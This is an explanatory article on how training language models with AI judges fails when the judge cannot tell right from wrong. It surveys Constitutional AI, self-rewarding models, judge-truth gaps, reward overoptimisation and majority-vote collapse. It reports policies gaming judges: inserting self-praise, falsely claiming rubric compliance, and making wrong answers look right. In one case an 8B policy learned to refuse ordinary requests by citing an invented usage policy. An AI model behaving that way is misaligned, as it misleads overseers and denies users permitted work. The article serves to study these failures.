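# How training on AI feedback fails when the judge is out of its depth

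## What is training on AI feedback, and when is a judge out of its depth?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using another model's judgments, instead of human ones, as the reward. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. A model can make the comparisons cheaply, and developers can run it again if they change their minds about what they want. However, training then also rewards answers that the judging model prefers by mistake.

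The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for producing answers. The model whose verdicts serve as the reward is called the judge. The same model can be both.

### One question through the loop

Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20% and later raises it by 20%, and we ask the policy how the final price compares with the original. The policy writes four answers, called rollouts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Two rollouts correctly conclude that the final price is 4% lower. One concludes that it is 4% higher, and one that it is unchanged, on the mistaken reasoning that the two changes cancel.

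The judge scores or ranks the four answers. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become slightly more probable and low-scoring ones slightly less. The process repeats for thousands of other questions, then starts again with answers from the updated policy.

Nobody in this loop supplies the right answer, and the update works the same way whether or not the judge spots the flaw in the cancelling argument. If the judge spots it, the policy gets better at percentages. Otherwise, the policy writes that argument more often, on this question and similar ones, because the same weights produce all its answers.

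### Constitutional AI and self-rewarding models

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant without any human labels marking harmful answers. RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels. For harmlessness, they instead used about ten plain-language principles, the "constitution", which they admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

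Their training had two stages. In the first, the researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. For example, one prompt asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app. The researchers then had the model criticise and rewrite its own answer several times, drawing a principle at random each time to guide the criticism and the rewrite. They fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to a principle. The researchers mixed these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a scoring model on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm.

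The team also tested whether models could judge answers. On 221 comparisons from earlier work, models picked the better answer well over 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly subtle tests of harmlessness. Larger models did better, and reasoning step by step before the verdict helped them further. Even so, Bai and colleagues said only that AI supervision may work if the supervisor's capability can grow in proportion to that of the model it supervises, and if the supervisor stays aligned with what people intend. Most of the later trouble with RLAIF concerns the first condition.

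Two years later, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on its own grades instead of a separate judge's. The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. For each new question, the model then wrote four answers and graded each out of 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the grades varied between attempts, the researchers averaged three. They combined the highest- and lowest-graded answers into a preference pair, with the higher-graded one marked as better, and discarded the pair if the grades tied. The first round of training used 3,964 such pairs and the second 6,942.

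GPT-4, acting as an outside evaluator, preferred the model trained for one round over its predecessor on 55.5% of test prompts and the predecessor on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. The second round brought a similar gain. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test that measures how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38%, 20.44% and 22.97% over three rounds, with a smaller gain each time. The experiment showed that a judge no larger than the policy can work, at least for general instruction-following and for a few rounds. The method did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning.

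### From verdicts to changed weights

Developers have several ways to turn a judge's opinions into an update, and the choice affects what happens to the judge's errors.

Constitutional AI relies on a reward model (Bai and colleagues call theirs a preference model), a separate network trained on many comparisons to give any answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The policy therefore learns from the judge only indirectly, through the reward model, which has to extrapolate to answers unlike any that the judge compared.

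Direct judge scoring removes this intermediary. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, uses it in one stage of training. For 60 steps, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge checks each answer against a constitution, and its verdict is the reward. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same question. Direct scoring has the advantage that the judge evaluates the policy's current answers, but it carries the risk that the policy can probe the judge directly.

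Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Yuan and colleagues used, needs neither a reward model nor a live score. It takes preference pairs and changes the policy so as to shrink this quantity for each pair:

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y) is the policy's current probability of an answer, π₀(y) is the probability under a frozen copy from before the update, and β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to that copy. The quantity falls as the policy shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, relative to the frozen copy. The formula uses only which answer won, so a pair graded 5 and 1 gives the same label as a pair graded 4 and 3.7. When both answers are wrong, the policy is still trained to favor the one that looked less bad.

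Leading developers use AI feedback in 2026, though they disclose the details unevenly. In the January 2026 post that introduced Claude's new constitution, Anthropic writes that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied their release, says that a grader in reinforcement learning may be a language model or a deterministic check. Anthropic also still employs crowdworkers to choose between answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the areas of improvement in alignment, but does not specify who or what does the grading.

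*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes simple rules and test cases as adequate for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, and the policy itself grades answers using rubrics, or written lists of criteria. Training improves the policy's answering and grading together, with only a minimal set of human annotations. This approach closely resembles the self-rewarding method, and it is now used in a large commercial model family.

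### What a judge gets wrong, and on which answers

A judge that accepts or rejects answers can err in two directions, and a single accuracy figure hides which. Its true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the policy answers a fraction p of questions correctly, the judge accepts this share of all answers:

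p × (true-positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (its true-positive rate) and 20% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). On easy questions, where the policy is right 80% of the time, the judge accepts 76% of answers, and about 95% of those are correct. On hard questions, where the policy is right 10% of the time, it accepts 27% of answers, and only a third of those are correct. Two-thirds of the rewards then go to wrong answers, even though the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates haven't changed. The judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers accepted minus the share that are correct, rises from −4 percentage points on the easy questions to +17 on the hard ones.

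In practice, the two rates also vary with the questions and with who wrote the answers. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They measure a self-judging model by its self-reward fidelity, which is the agreement between its verdicts and those of a trusted outside evaluator (GPT-5 in their experiments) on answers that the model's current version has just written. For accept-or-reject verdicts, this is the fraction on which the two agree. A score computed on an earlier version's answers would be a different quantity. They also computed the disagreement for each question, and they point out that a high value means the model judges answers to that question badly, even if it doesn't find the question hard to answer.

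In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a judge's verdicts shifted during a single training run. The model being trained was for virtual try-on, which generates pictures of a person wearing a chosen garment, and its reward was based on a rubric. The judge marked 11% of rubric items as failed in the first five steps and 14% over the next fourteen. This fell to 3% by step 40, when the reward peaked, and rose to 19% by the end of the run. The paper attributes this to the judge giving different verdicts on outputs of similar quality at different points in training. Whatever the cause, a judge that passes 97% of items hardly distinguishes one output from another, which leaves the model little to learn from.

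Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own training environments, the simulated computers on which models practise tasks. Some of these showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and the reward favoured attempts that guessed common credentials such as "admin". Staff had tested the environments for loopholes before use, but Anthropic reports that the tests relied on older, weaker models, which could not find certain exploits that Claude Mythos 5.1 later found. Some older environments had also not been re-audited after testing improved. The audit that followed showed that around half of the computer-use environments either encouraged such behaviour or made it possible.

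Whether a judge is good depends on which questions it is judging and whose answers. A judge's reliable range is the set of questions and answers on which its verdicts track real quality well enough to train on. Outside that range, the judge is out of its depth. Because training changes a policy's answers, it can move them outside the range even when the judge and the questions stay the same.

### Checking and producing

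A model can improve by judging itself largely because judging an answer often takes less skill than writing it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can require an enormous search, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Similarly, someone unsure of the argument in the shop question can start from a price of 100, get 80 and then 96, and reject the claim that the changes cancel.

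Programs can do some of this checking without judgment. A proof checker verifies that each step of a proof in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how the proof was found. A unit test runs code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. In both cases, the producer had to search among many candidates, while the checker mechanically checks just one. But a unit test covers only the inputs its author thought of, and a proof checker cannot establish that the formal statement captures the intended question.

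The advantage shrinks, and can vanish, when the answer is an argument in ordinary prose with one subtle error. The judge has to search for a flaw without knowing where it is or whether there is one. Length makes this worse. A judge that wrongly objects to a sound step only 2% of the time, and rejects any argument in which it sees a fault, will reject about 55% of sound forty-step arguments. If the judge is made more lenient, it starts to pass arguments that contain a single false step.

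Detecting some errors also requires knowledge that a judge cannot get by reading the answer more carefully. A judge without knowledge of a drug's safe dose cannot tell whether a well-written paragraph gives the right one. When the judge and policy are the same model, the false information that produced an error is still in the model when it grades the answer.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes much the same practical distinction. In mathematics and coding, a program can often compare the outcome with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers use rubrics that break quality into explicit criteria, and a language model assesses each one, so training depends heavily on how good that model is. The early history of RLAIF is consistent with this distinction. Constitutional AI succeeded with judgements such as recognising that an answer helps someone break into a neighbour's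 network, which is easier than most things a model does. Yuan and colleagues' experiment made no progress in mathematics, which is also consistent, although we can't tell from their results whether the judge was weak or the policy seldom wrote a correct answer for it to pick.

### Four kinds of decline that are easy to confuse

Reports of models getting worse through their own output use several terms loosely, and sometimes call all such failures "collapse". These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

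Reward hacking means exploiting a weakness in the reward to raise the measured score without raising the quality it stands for. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a clear case from a model being trained to predict what a computer system would return after an action. The model began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. These phrases raised the judge's scores but did not make the predictions more accurate.

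Model collapse is the loss of diversity, and then of quality, that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on text that earlier models wrote. It can happen without a judge, because each generation learns from a sample of the previous one's output, and whatever was rare in that output tends to drop out of the sample.

A model can also lose variety in a single round of preference training, even if the judge is right every time. The reward favours the best-liked answer, so the model learns to give that answer more often and the alternatives less often. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes one version of this, "default collapse", in which a model's answers to questions that allow several stances concentrate on one of them. In one of its runs, a reward model pushed answers toward the same end of a scale throughout training. This narrowing may be harmless for a sum with one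 right answer, but it is a loss on questions where reasonable people differ, and accuracy scores would not detect it.

Context collapse happens when a model, while working, rewrites its accumulated notes into a much shorter version and discards details it will need later. Its weights don't change, so the model is as capable as before, but it has worse notes to work from.

"Self-poisoning" is an informal name for the loop in which a model's bad outputs become its later inputs, as prompts, working notes or training text. It differs from data poisoning in the security sense, where an attacker plants the bad material. Context collapse is an example within one task, and model collapse is an example across generations of models. Reward hacking becomes part of the loop when the next round of training uses answers that fooled the judge as examples of good work.

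## Why does an unreliable judge reward convincing errors?

A judge usually receives a question and an answer, without a reference solution. It could solve the problem itself, but it reads the candidate's argument before giving a verdict, and it can reach that verdict just by checking whether the argument resembles a correct one. Orderly steps and a definite conclusion are signs of a correct answer, but many wrong answers have them too, including the cancelling argument in the shop question.

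*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a judge that is out of its depth as scoring plausibility instead of correctness. Without an answer key, Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before any training, even though it was instructed to solve each problem independently. Training then makes the accepted answers more frequent. If making a wrong answer look right is easier for the policy than finding the right one, the policy will mostly learn to make wrong answers look right.

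### How far acceptance can run ahead of accuracy

The earlier formula for the share of answers accepted also gives the judge–truth gap. Replace the true-positive rate with 1 minus the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and subtract the policy's accuracy:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, and the term after the minus sign can only lower the total. So whatever the judge does:

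gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

Even a judge that accepts every answer can overrate a policy that is right 90% of the time by only 10 percentage points, but it can overrate one that is right 20% of the time by 80 points.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 190 right answers and 560 wrong ones, so only about a quarter of the answers it accepts are right. Its acceptance rate is 75%, which is 55 points above the policy's accuracy of 20%. Now suppose training teaches the policy to write more persuasive errors, so that the judge accepts 90% of the wrong answers. The acceptance rate rises to 91% and the gap grows to 71 points. The measured reward has risen by 16 points, but the policy still gets 200 answers right.

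Suppose we take the same numbers and form preference pairs by matching accepted answers with rejected ones at random. At the start, both answers are wrong in about 72% of the pairs, and the only consistent difference between them is whatever made the judge accept one. Another 24% correctly rank a right answer above a wrong one, and 3% do the reverse, so the judge still favours correctness by about eight pairs to one. Once the policy has exploited the judge to the point where it accepts 90% of wrong answers, that ratio falls to about two to one, and the judge's verdicts teach the policy less about correctness.

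### Zhou's experiment

Zhou tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, using Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the main runs, one 4-billion-parameter model was both policy and judge. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, and the judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 and accepted those scoring 0.5 or more. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one on the same question and updated the policy with DPO. Separately, a program compared the policy's final answers on 1,319 test questions with the dataset's solutions. Zhou hid this check, the "hidden anchor", from both the policy and the judge and never used it as a reward.

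Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs with different random seeds, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy ended at 73.5 percentage points, close to its maximum of 79. The judge at first accepted correct answers 31 points more often than wrong ones, but in the run that Zhou reports in most detail, this difference shrank to 6 points. When Zhou continued for five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

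Because the same model served as policy and judge, training might have made the judge more lenient. Zhou therefore froze the original judge and showed it the policy's wrong answers from before and after training, on a smaller set of 128 questions. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the rise came from changes in the answers. The errors that passed after training were shorter on average than the earlier ones and no more decorated, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers produced after training, which limits how much a panel or a stronger judge can help. Making the judge commit to its own answer first worked far better.

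A control run points to the reward as the cause. Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but based the reward on exact matches with the known solutions instead of the judge's verdicts. The judge–truth gap then moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three points. In the main runs, the reported success rate climbed by more than 20 points while accuracy stayed flat. This doesn't show that the bad judge prevented much learning, because even a perfect reward improved accuracy only slightly in so short a training run.

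### Where the gap was small

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by switching off its reasoning and having it return only a short structured answer, which left many errors for the judge to miss. When allowed to reason step by step, the 4B model began at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time and the gap was −4.1 points, meaning the judge accepted fewer answers than were correct.

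However, the gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the reasoning run, which Zhou did with only one seed, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers for it to accept. The same judge would be much less safe on questions that the policy usually gets wrong.

Larger models also failed in the suppressed setting. Across Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 14B, the final gap on 128 test questions ranged from 53 to 64 points. The 8B judge was the strictest of these at the start, accepting 44% of wrong answers, but after training, that same original judge accepted 93% of the policy's wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B was less affected. It accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at first, so training had fewer accepted errors to reinforce.

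Whether the pass rate became inflated also depended on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed near 24%. The other two runs showed no significant inflation. Answer length is not a dependable warning sign, because the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40% in the three affected runs, whereas the wrong answers that Qwen3 got past its judge had become shorter.

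All of these are small models, and most of the training was on grade-school arithmetic. Zhou's code experiment is a useful complement because the model's accuracy was low without any suppression. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned normally and wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The same model then judged the programs without running them. Zhou did no training, and instead took the program the judge preferred from a set of between one and sixteen. As the set grew from one program to sixteen, the gap rose from 20 points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

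Selection alone can expose the judge's errors, since each extra candidate is another chance to produce a wrong program that looks right. The judge's instructions also affected the results. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the selected programs under a strict instruction, the share it accepted was 11 points below the share that were correct. Under a more lenient instruction, it was 72 points above. Because the programs were the same, the acceptance rate of a judge that tracked correctness should have changed much less.

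### Over-optimising a reward model

Researchers had measured a similar effect before developers widely used language models as judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a policy can be optimised against an imperfect reward model before its true quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

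At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted the curve against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original policy and the optimised one. KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over answers, so d tells us roughly how far the policy has moved. For best-of-n sampling, which means writing n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest, the gain in gold score was

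R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes how much true quality the policy gains as it starts to move, and β describes how quickly further movement erodes that gain. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where errors in the proxy have removed half the gain the policy would have made if quality had kept rising at its initial rate. At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. The logarithm makes the reinforcement-learning curve bend more gently. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and the formula then fit a new experiment with n up to 60,000.

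Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, which suggests that in this range the proxy's quality mattered more than the policy's size.

The paper offers two explanations, both forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The first is noise. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, choosing answers with high proxy scores selects partly for noise that happened to raise the score, and only half of the apparent gain is real. Under the paper's assumptions, this kind of noise slows the rise in quality but can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a change in the answers. Optimisation moves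 the policy towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and the policy could then write answers far too long for this to hold.

The same curve appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect. Because DPO learns only from the preference pairs, this result suggests that a policy can over-optimise a judge's recorded preferences without querying the judge during the update.

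Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their model, the average improvement in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. Because the data enter through a logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of only about 2.3 in K. Past that point, the policy moves further without the information to tell whether it is improving. A square-root-logarithmic curve also fitted experiments in which a 70B gold model labelled the comparisons. In the theory, though, the gold scores are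 independent draws from a bell curve, so the formula is a better guide to how gains scale than to where a particular training run should stop.

Accuracy in Zhou's experiment never showed the initial rise that Gao and colleagues found, probably because the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, had few better answers to find. The small gain from a perfect reward supports this explanation.

### Which errors training finds first

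An error that a judge would accept is harmless in training if the policy never makes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) based a prediction on this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. For each known flaw in a judge, they multiplied how often the starting policy made the corresponding error by how often the judge accepted it. They call the product exposure, and it gives the expected number of rewards from that flaw per training step.

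The researchers planted 14 crude patterns in a small policy's fine-tuning data, in varying amounts, then trained the policy against seven judges. One pattern was an answer consisting of a single opening brace, which one judge accepted on 63% of problems even though it had the correct answer for comparison. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six.

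All the exploitation occurred on hard questions because of how the training algorithm weights accepted answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each answer's reward with the average for its group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. On a hard question, an error that fools the judge may be the only accepted answer, in which case training reinforces it most strongly.

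Planting the patterns limits what we can infer about ordinary training. Without planting, the policy produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. But subtle errors don't need planting, because a policy working on problems too hard for it makes them constantly. If exploitation depends on how often an error appears during training, subtle errors should be the first that training amplifies, although Lyu and colleagues didn't test them.

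In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied biases closer to those of real judges. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's rubric scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or explicit self-praise. They used the score without the bonus to check whether the policy was still improving at the task. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell.

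Features that already accompanied good answers spread sooner. On an instruction-following dataset, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in successful answers than in failures, and the model began exploiting them around step 116. Self-praise appeared more often in failures, and the model began exploiting it around step 478. A developer who stops checking after a few hundred normal-looking steps could miss this later exploitation. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

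### Self-praise and other reports from 2025 and 2026

Self-praise can also appear when nobody has deliberately rewarded it. The policy in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned to insert claims of success into its predictions of computer output and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The judge uses a rubric to score each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy, by comparing it with the real system's output. Because no model can predict a timestamp or a process number exactly, the judge checks only whether such values look valid. This leniency may have let the policy exploit the judge.

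The Qwen team made several repairs. For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and marks it right or wrong, and the team mixes this result with the judge's score in a ratio of one to nine. The judge's instructions now identify content that has only one correct value, and self-praise there earns nothing. Finally, software extracts the prediction from the rest of the policy's output, so flattering remarks in the policy's reasoning never reach the judge. The team says the combined reward converged stably. Its account is qualitative, so we can't tell which repair helped most.

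*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed its answers met the rubric when they lacked the derivation the question asked for. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers for claims of correctness or compliance. Not every flagged answer was bad, but the judge could no longer tell many of them apart. On 41% of questions, it gave all eight answers full marks under the rubric.

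The same problem occurs when the prompt is optimized instead of the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote prompts to raise a judge's score. The program detected that the judge favoured certain keywords, and it made every explanation open with boilerplate full of them. The developers had tuned that judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but it agreed 52% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

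The errors a judge rewards can be less blatant than self-praise. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, they asked three stronger models to check the rubric items that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In about a third of the wrongly credited items they analysed, the rubric asked for two things and the answer supplied only one. On HealthBench, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A stronger judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but judges shown no rubric still preferred the original model to the trained one. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, and the rubric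 mostly rewarded completeness.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with modern judges. They trained judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. When the trained judges gave a score directly, most policies eventually reached the maximum reward of 9, but the scores gpt-oss-120b gave every policy had fallen by the end. Using a bigger trained judge only delayed this. When 4B and 8B judges reasoned before scoring, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the higher scores did not mean the training had succeeded.

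One policy, an 8B model, learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite a usage policy it had invented, and then assess its own refusal as correct. It did this consistently across more than 100 answers the team inspected. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5. A second, stronger judge had therefore confirmed the false improvement, which became clear only from reading the answers.

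## What happens when a model's agreement with itself is the reward?

Some researchers have trained a model by rewarding it for agreeing with itself, instead of having a judge evaluate its answers. This helps to the extent that the answers the model gives most often, or most confidently, are right.

With a majority-vote reward, the model answers a question several times, and a program extracts the final result from each rollout. Rollouts that match the most common result earn 1, and the rest earn 0. Despite the name, the most common result may have far less than half the votes. In the shop question, two of the four rollouts gave the right figure and the other two disagreed with each other, so the vote rewards the two correct rollouts. If two rollouts had used the cancelling argument and only one had found the right figure, the vote would have rewarded "unchanged". The winning result is called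 a pseudo-label because training treats it as correct with no outside check.

Confidence rewards use the probabilities the model assigned to tokens (words or pieces of words) as it wrote, rather than comparing final results. The simplest is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Trajectory-level entropy is the average log-probability per token. Token-level entropy favours answers where the model gave most of the probability to a few options for the next token. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities were from an even spread over the whole vocabulary.

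### How the leading answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally means that a program compares answers with a key. The unsupervised version has no key.)

The usual training objective is the expected reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from a starting model, so a small β lets the policy move far from that model. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward.

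Let p be the total probability of all rollouts that end in the majority answer. These have r = 1, so their probability grows by a factor of e^(1/β). All others have r = 0 and keep their weight of 1 − p. After rescaling, the new probability of the majority answer is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). If β = 1 and the model initially gives the majority answer 40% of the time, p rises from 0.40 to 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three.

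Each of these figures is an upper bound, because a real training step is one gradient update, which moves p only part of the way towards p′. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong answer that starts at 0.40 climbs through the same values as a right one.

The calculation treats the policy from the previous round as the new starting model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, repeated rounds would leave p at 0.64. In practice this protection is very weak, because developers choose a small β. He and colleagues tried β = 0.005, for which e^(1/β) is e^200, so even a penalty tied to the original model would let the probability of almost any answer approach 1. In their experiments, the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

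He and colleagues turned the calculation into a theorem. If the majority answer to a question never changes during training and every update raises its probability p, then p converges to 1. The model ends up giving only that answer, and the different lines of reasoning that lead to it keep their original proportions. Because p could rise forever and still level off below 1, the proof also assumes that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance from p to p′. If every update covered the whole distance, the remaining probability 1 − p would eventually be multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, shrinking to 37% of its previous value when β = 1.

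To test this, the team trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On every problem, the answer that led at the start stayed in the lead. Its share of the votes rose from under 7% to 99% by step 50 on one problem, and from between 11% and 15% to more than 98% on the other three. An earlier paper, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), proved that majority-vote training drives the top answer's probability to 1 and pointed out that this is reward hacking whenever that answer is wrong.

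With only eight rollouts, as in ordinary training, luck can decide which of two close answers leads. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling error from the case in which the model's most probable answer is wrong. More rollouts reduce only the sampling error. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time. A vote among nine rollouts yields the right label about 27% of the time, but a vote among 101 does so only 2% of the time. Developers can mask labels from split votes or give them less weight, but the vote count can't distinguish a wrong answer with a decisive majority from a right one.

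Most confidence rewards have a similar effect. Training on trajectory-level entropy, for example, multiplies each answer's probability by a power of itself. If that power is 1, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. He and colleagues sketch a proof that rewards that rise with the model's own probability for an answer keep making the most likely answer more dominant. Self-certainty also favours concentrated probabilities, but it doesn't strictly follow this pattern and needs a separate argument.

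When a majority vote is the judge, its acceptance rate therefore approaches 100% on every question, whether or not the answers are correct. Once the votes are unanimous, the judge–truth gap is at its maximum of 1 minus accuracy.

### Early gains and later collapse

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself works well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using majority votes among 32 rollouts, then tested it on competition problems outside the training set. Its accuracy peaked at about double the original model's. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched that of training on true answers.

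The third set was DAPO, about 17,000 problems taken mostly from a competition-training website. When the model trained on this set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, whereas training on true answers kept improving it. As accuracy fell, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The researchers read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. They note that this policy is optimal under the reward, because a model that gives one answer to everything always agrees with itself. Training on the MATH dataset for more than two passes also led to collapse.

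He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the fall. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on DAPO-17k with eight rollouts per question, and measured its accuracy on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on true answers. Then the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Reward accuracy, the share of rollouts on which the vote reward agrees with the reward an answer key would give, also fell.

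They varied four settings for each of five self-generated rewards:

- Sampling at a lower temperature, which makes rollouts more alike, brought instability sooner under majority voting. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak.
- Splitting each batch of 64 questions into updates on one question at a time caused collapse within 20 steps, because later updates relied on votes from a policy that had already changed.
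- More rollouts made things worse. With 32 per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it lasted the full pass through the data.
- The KL penalty, as already noted, made little difference.

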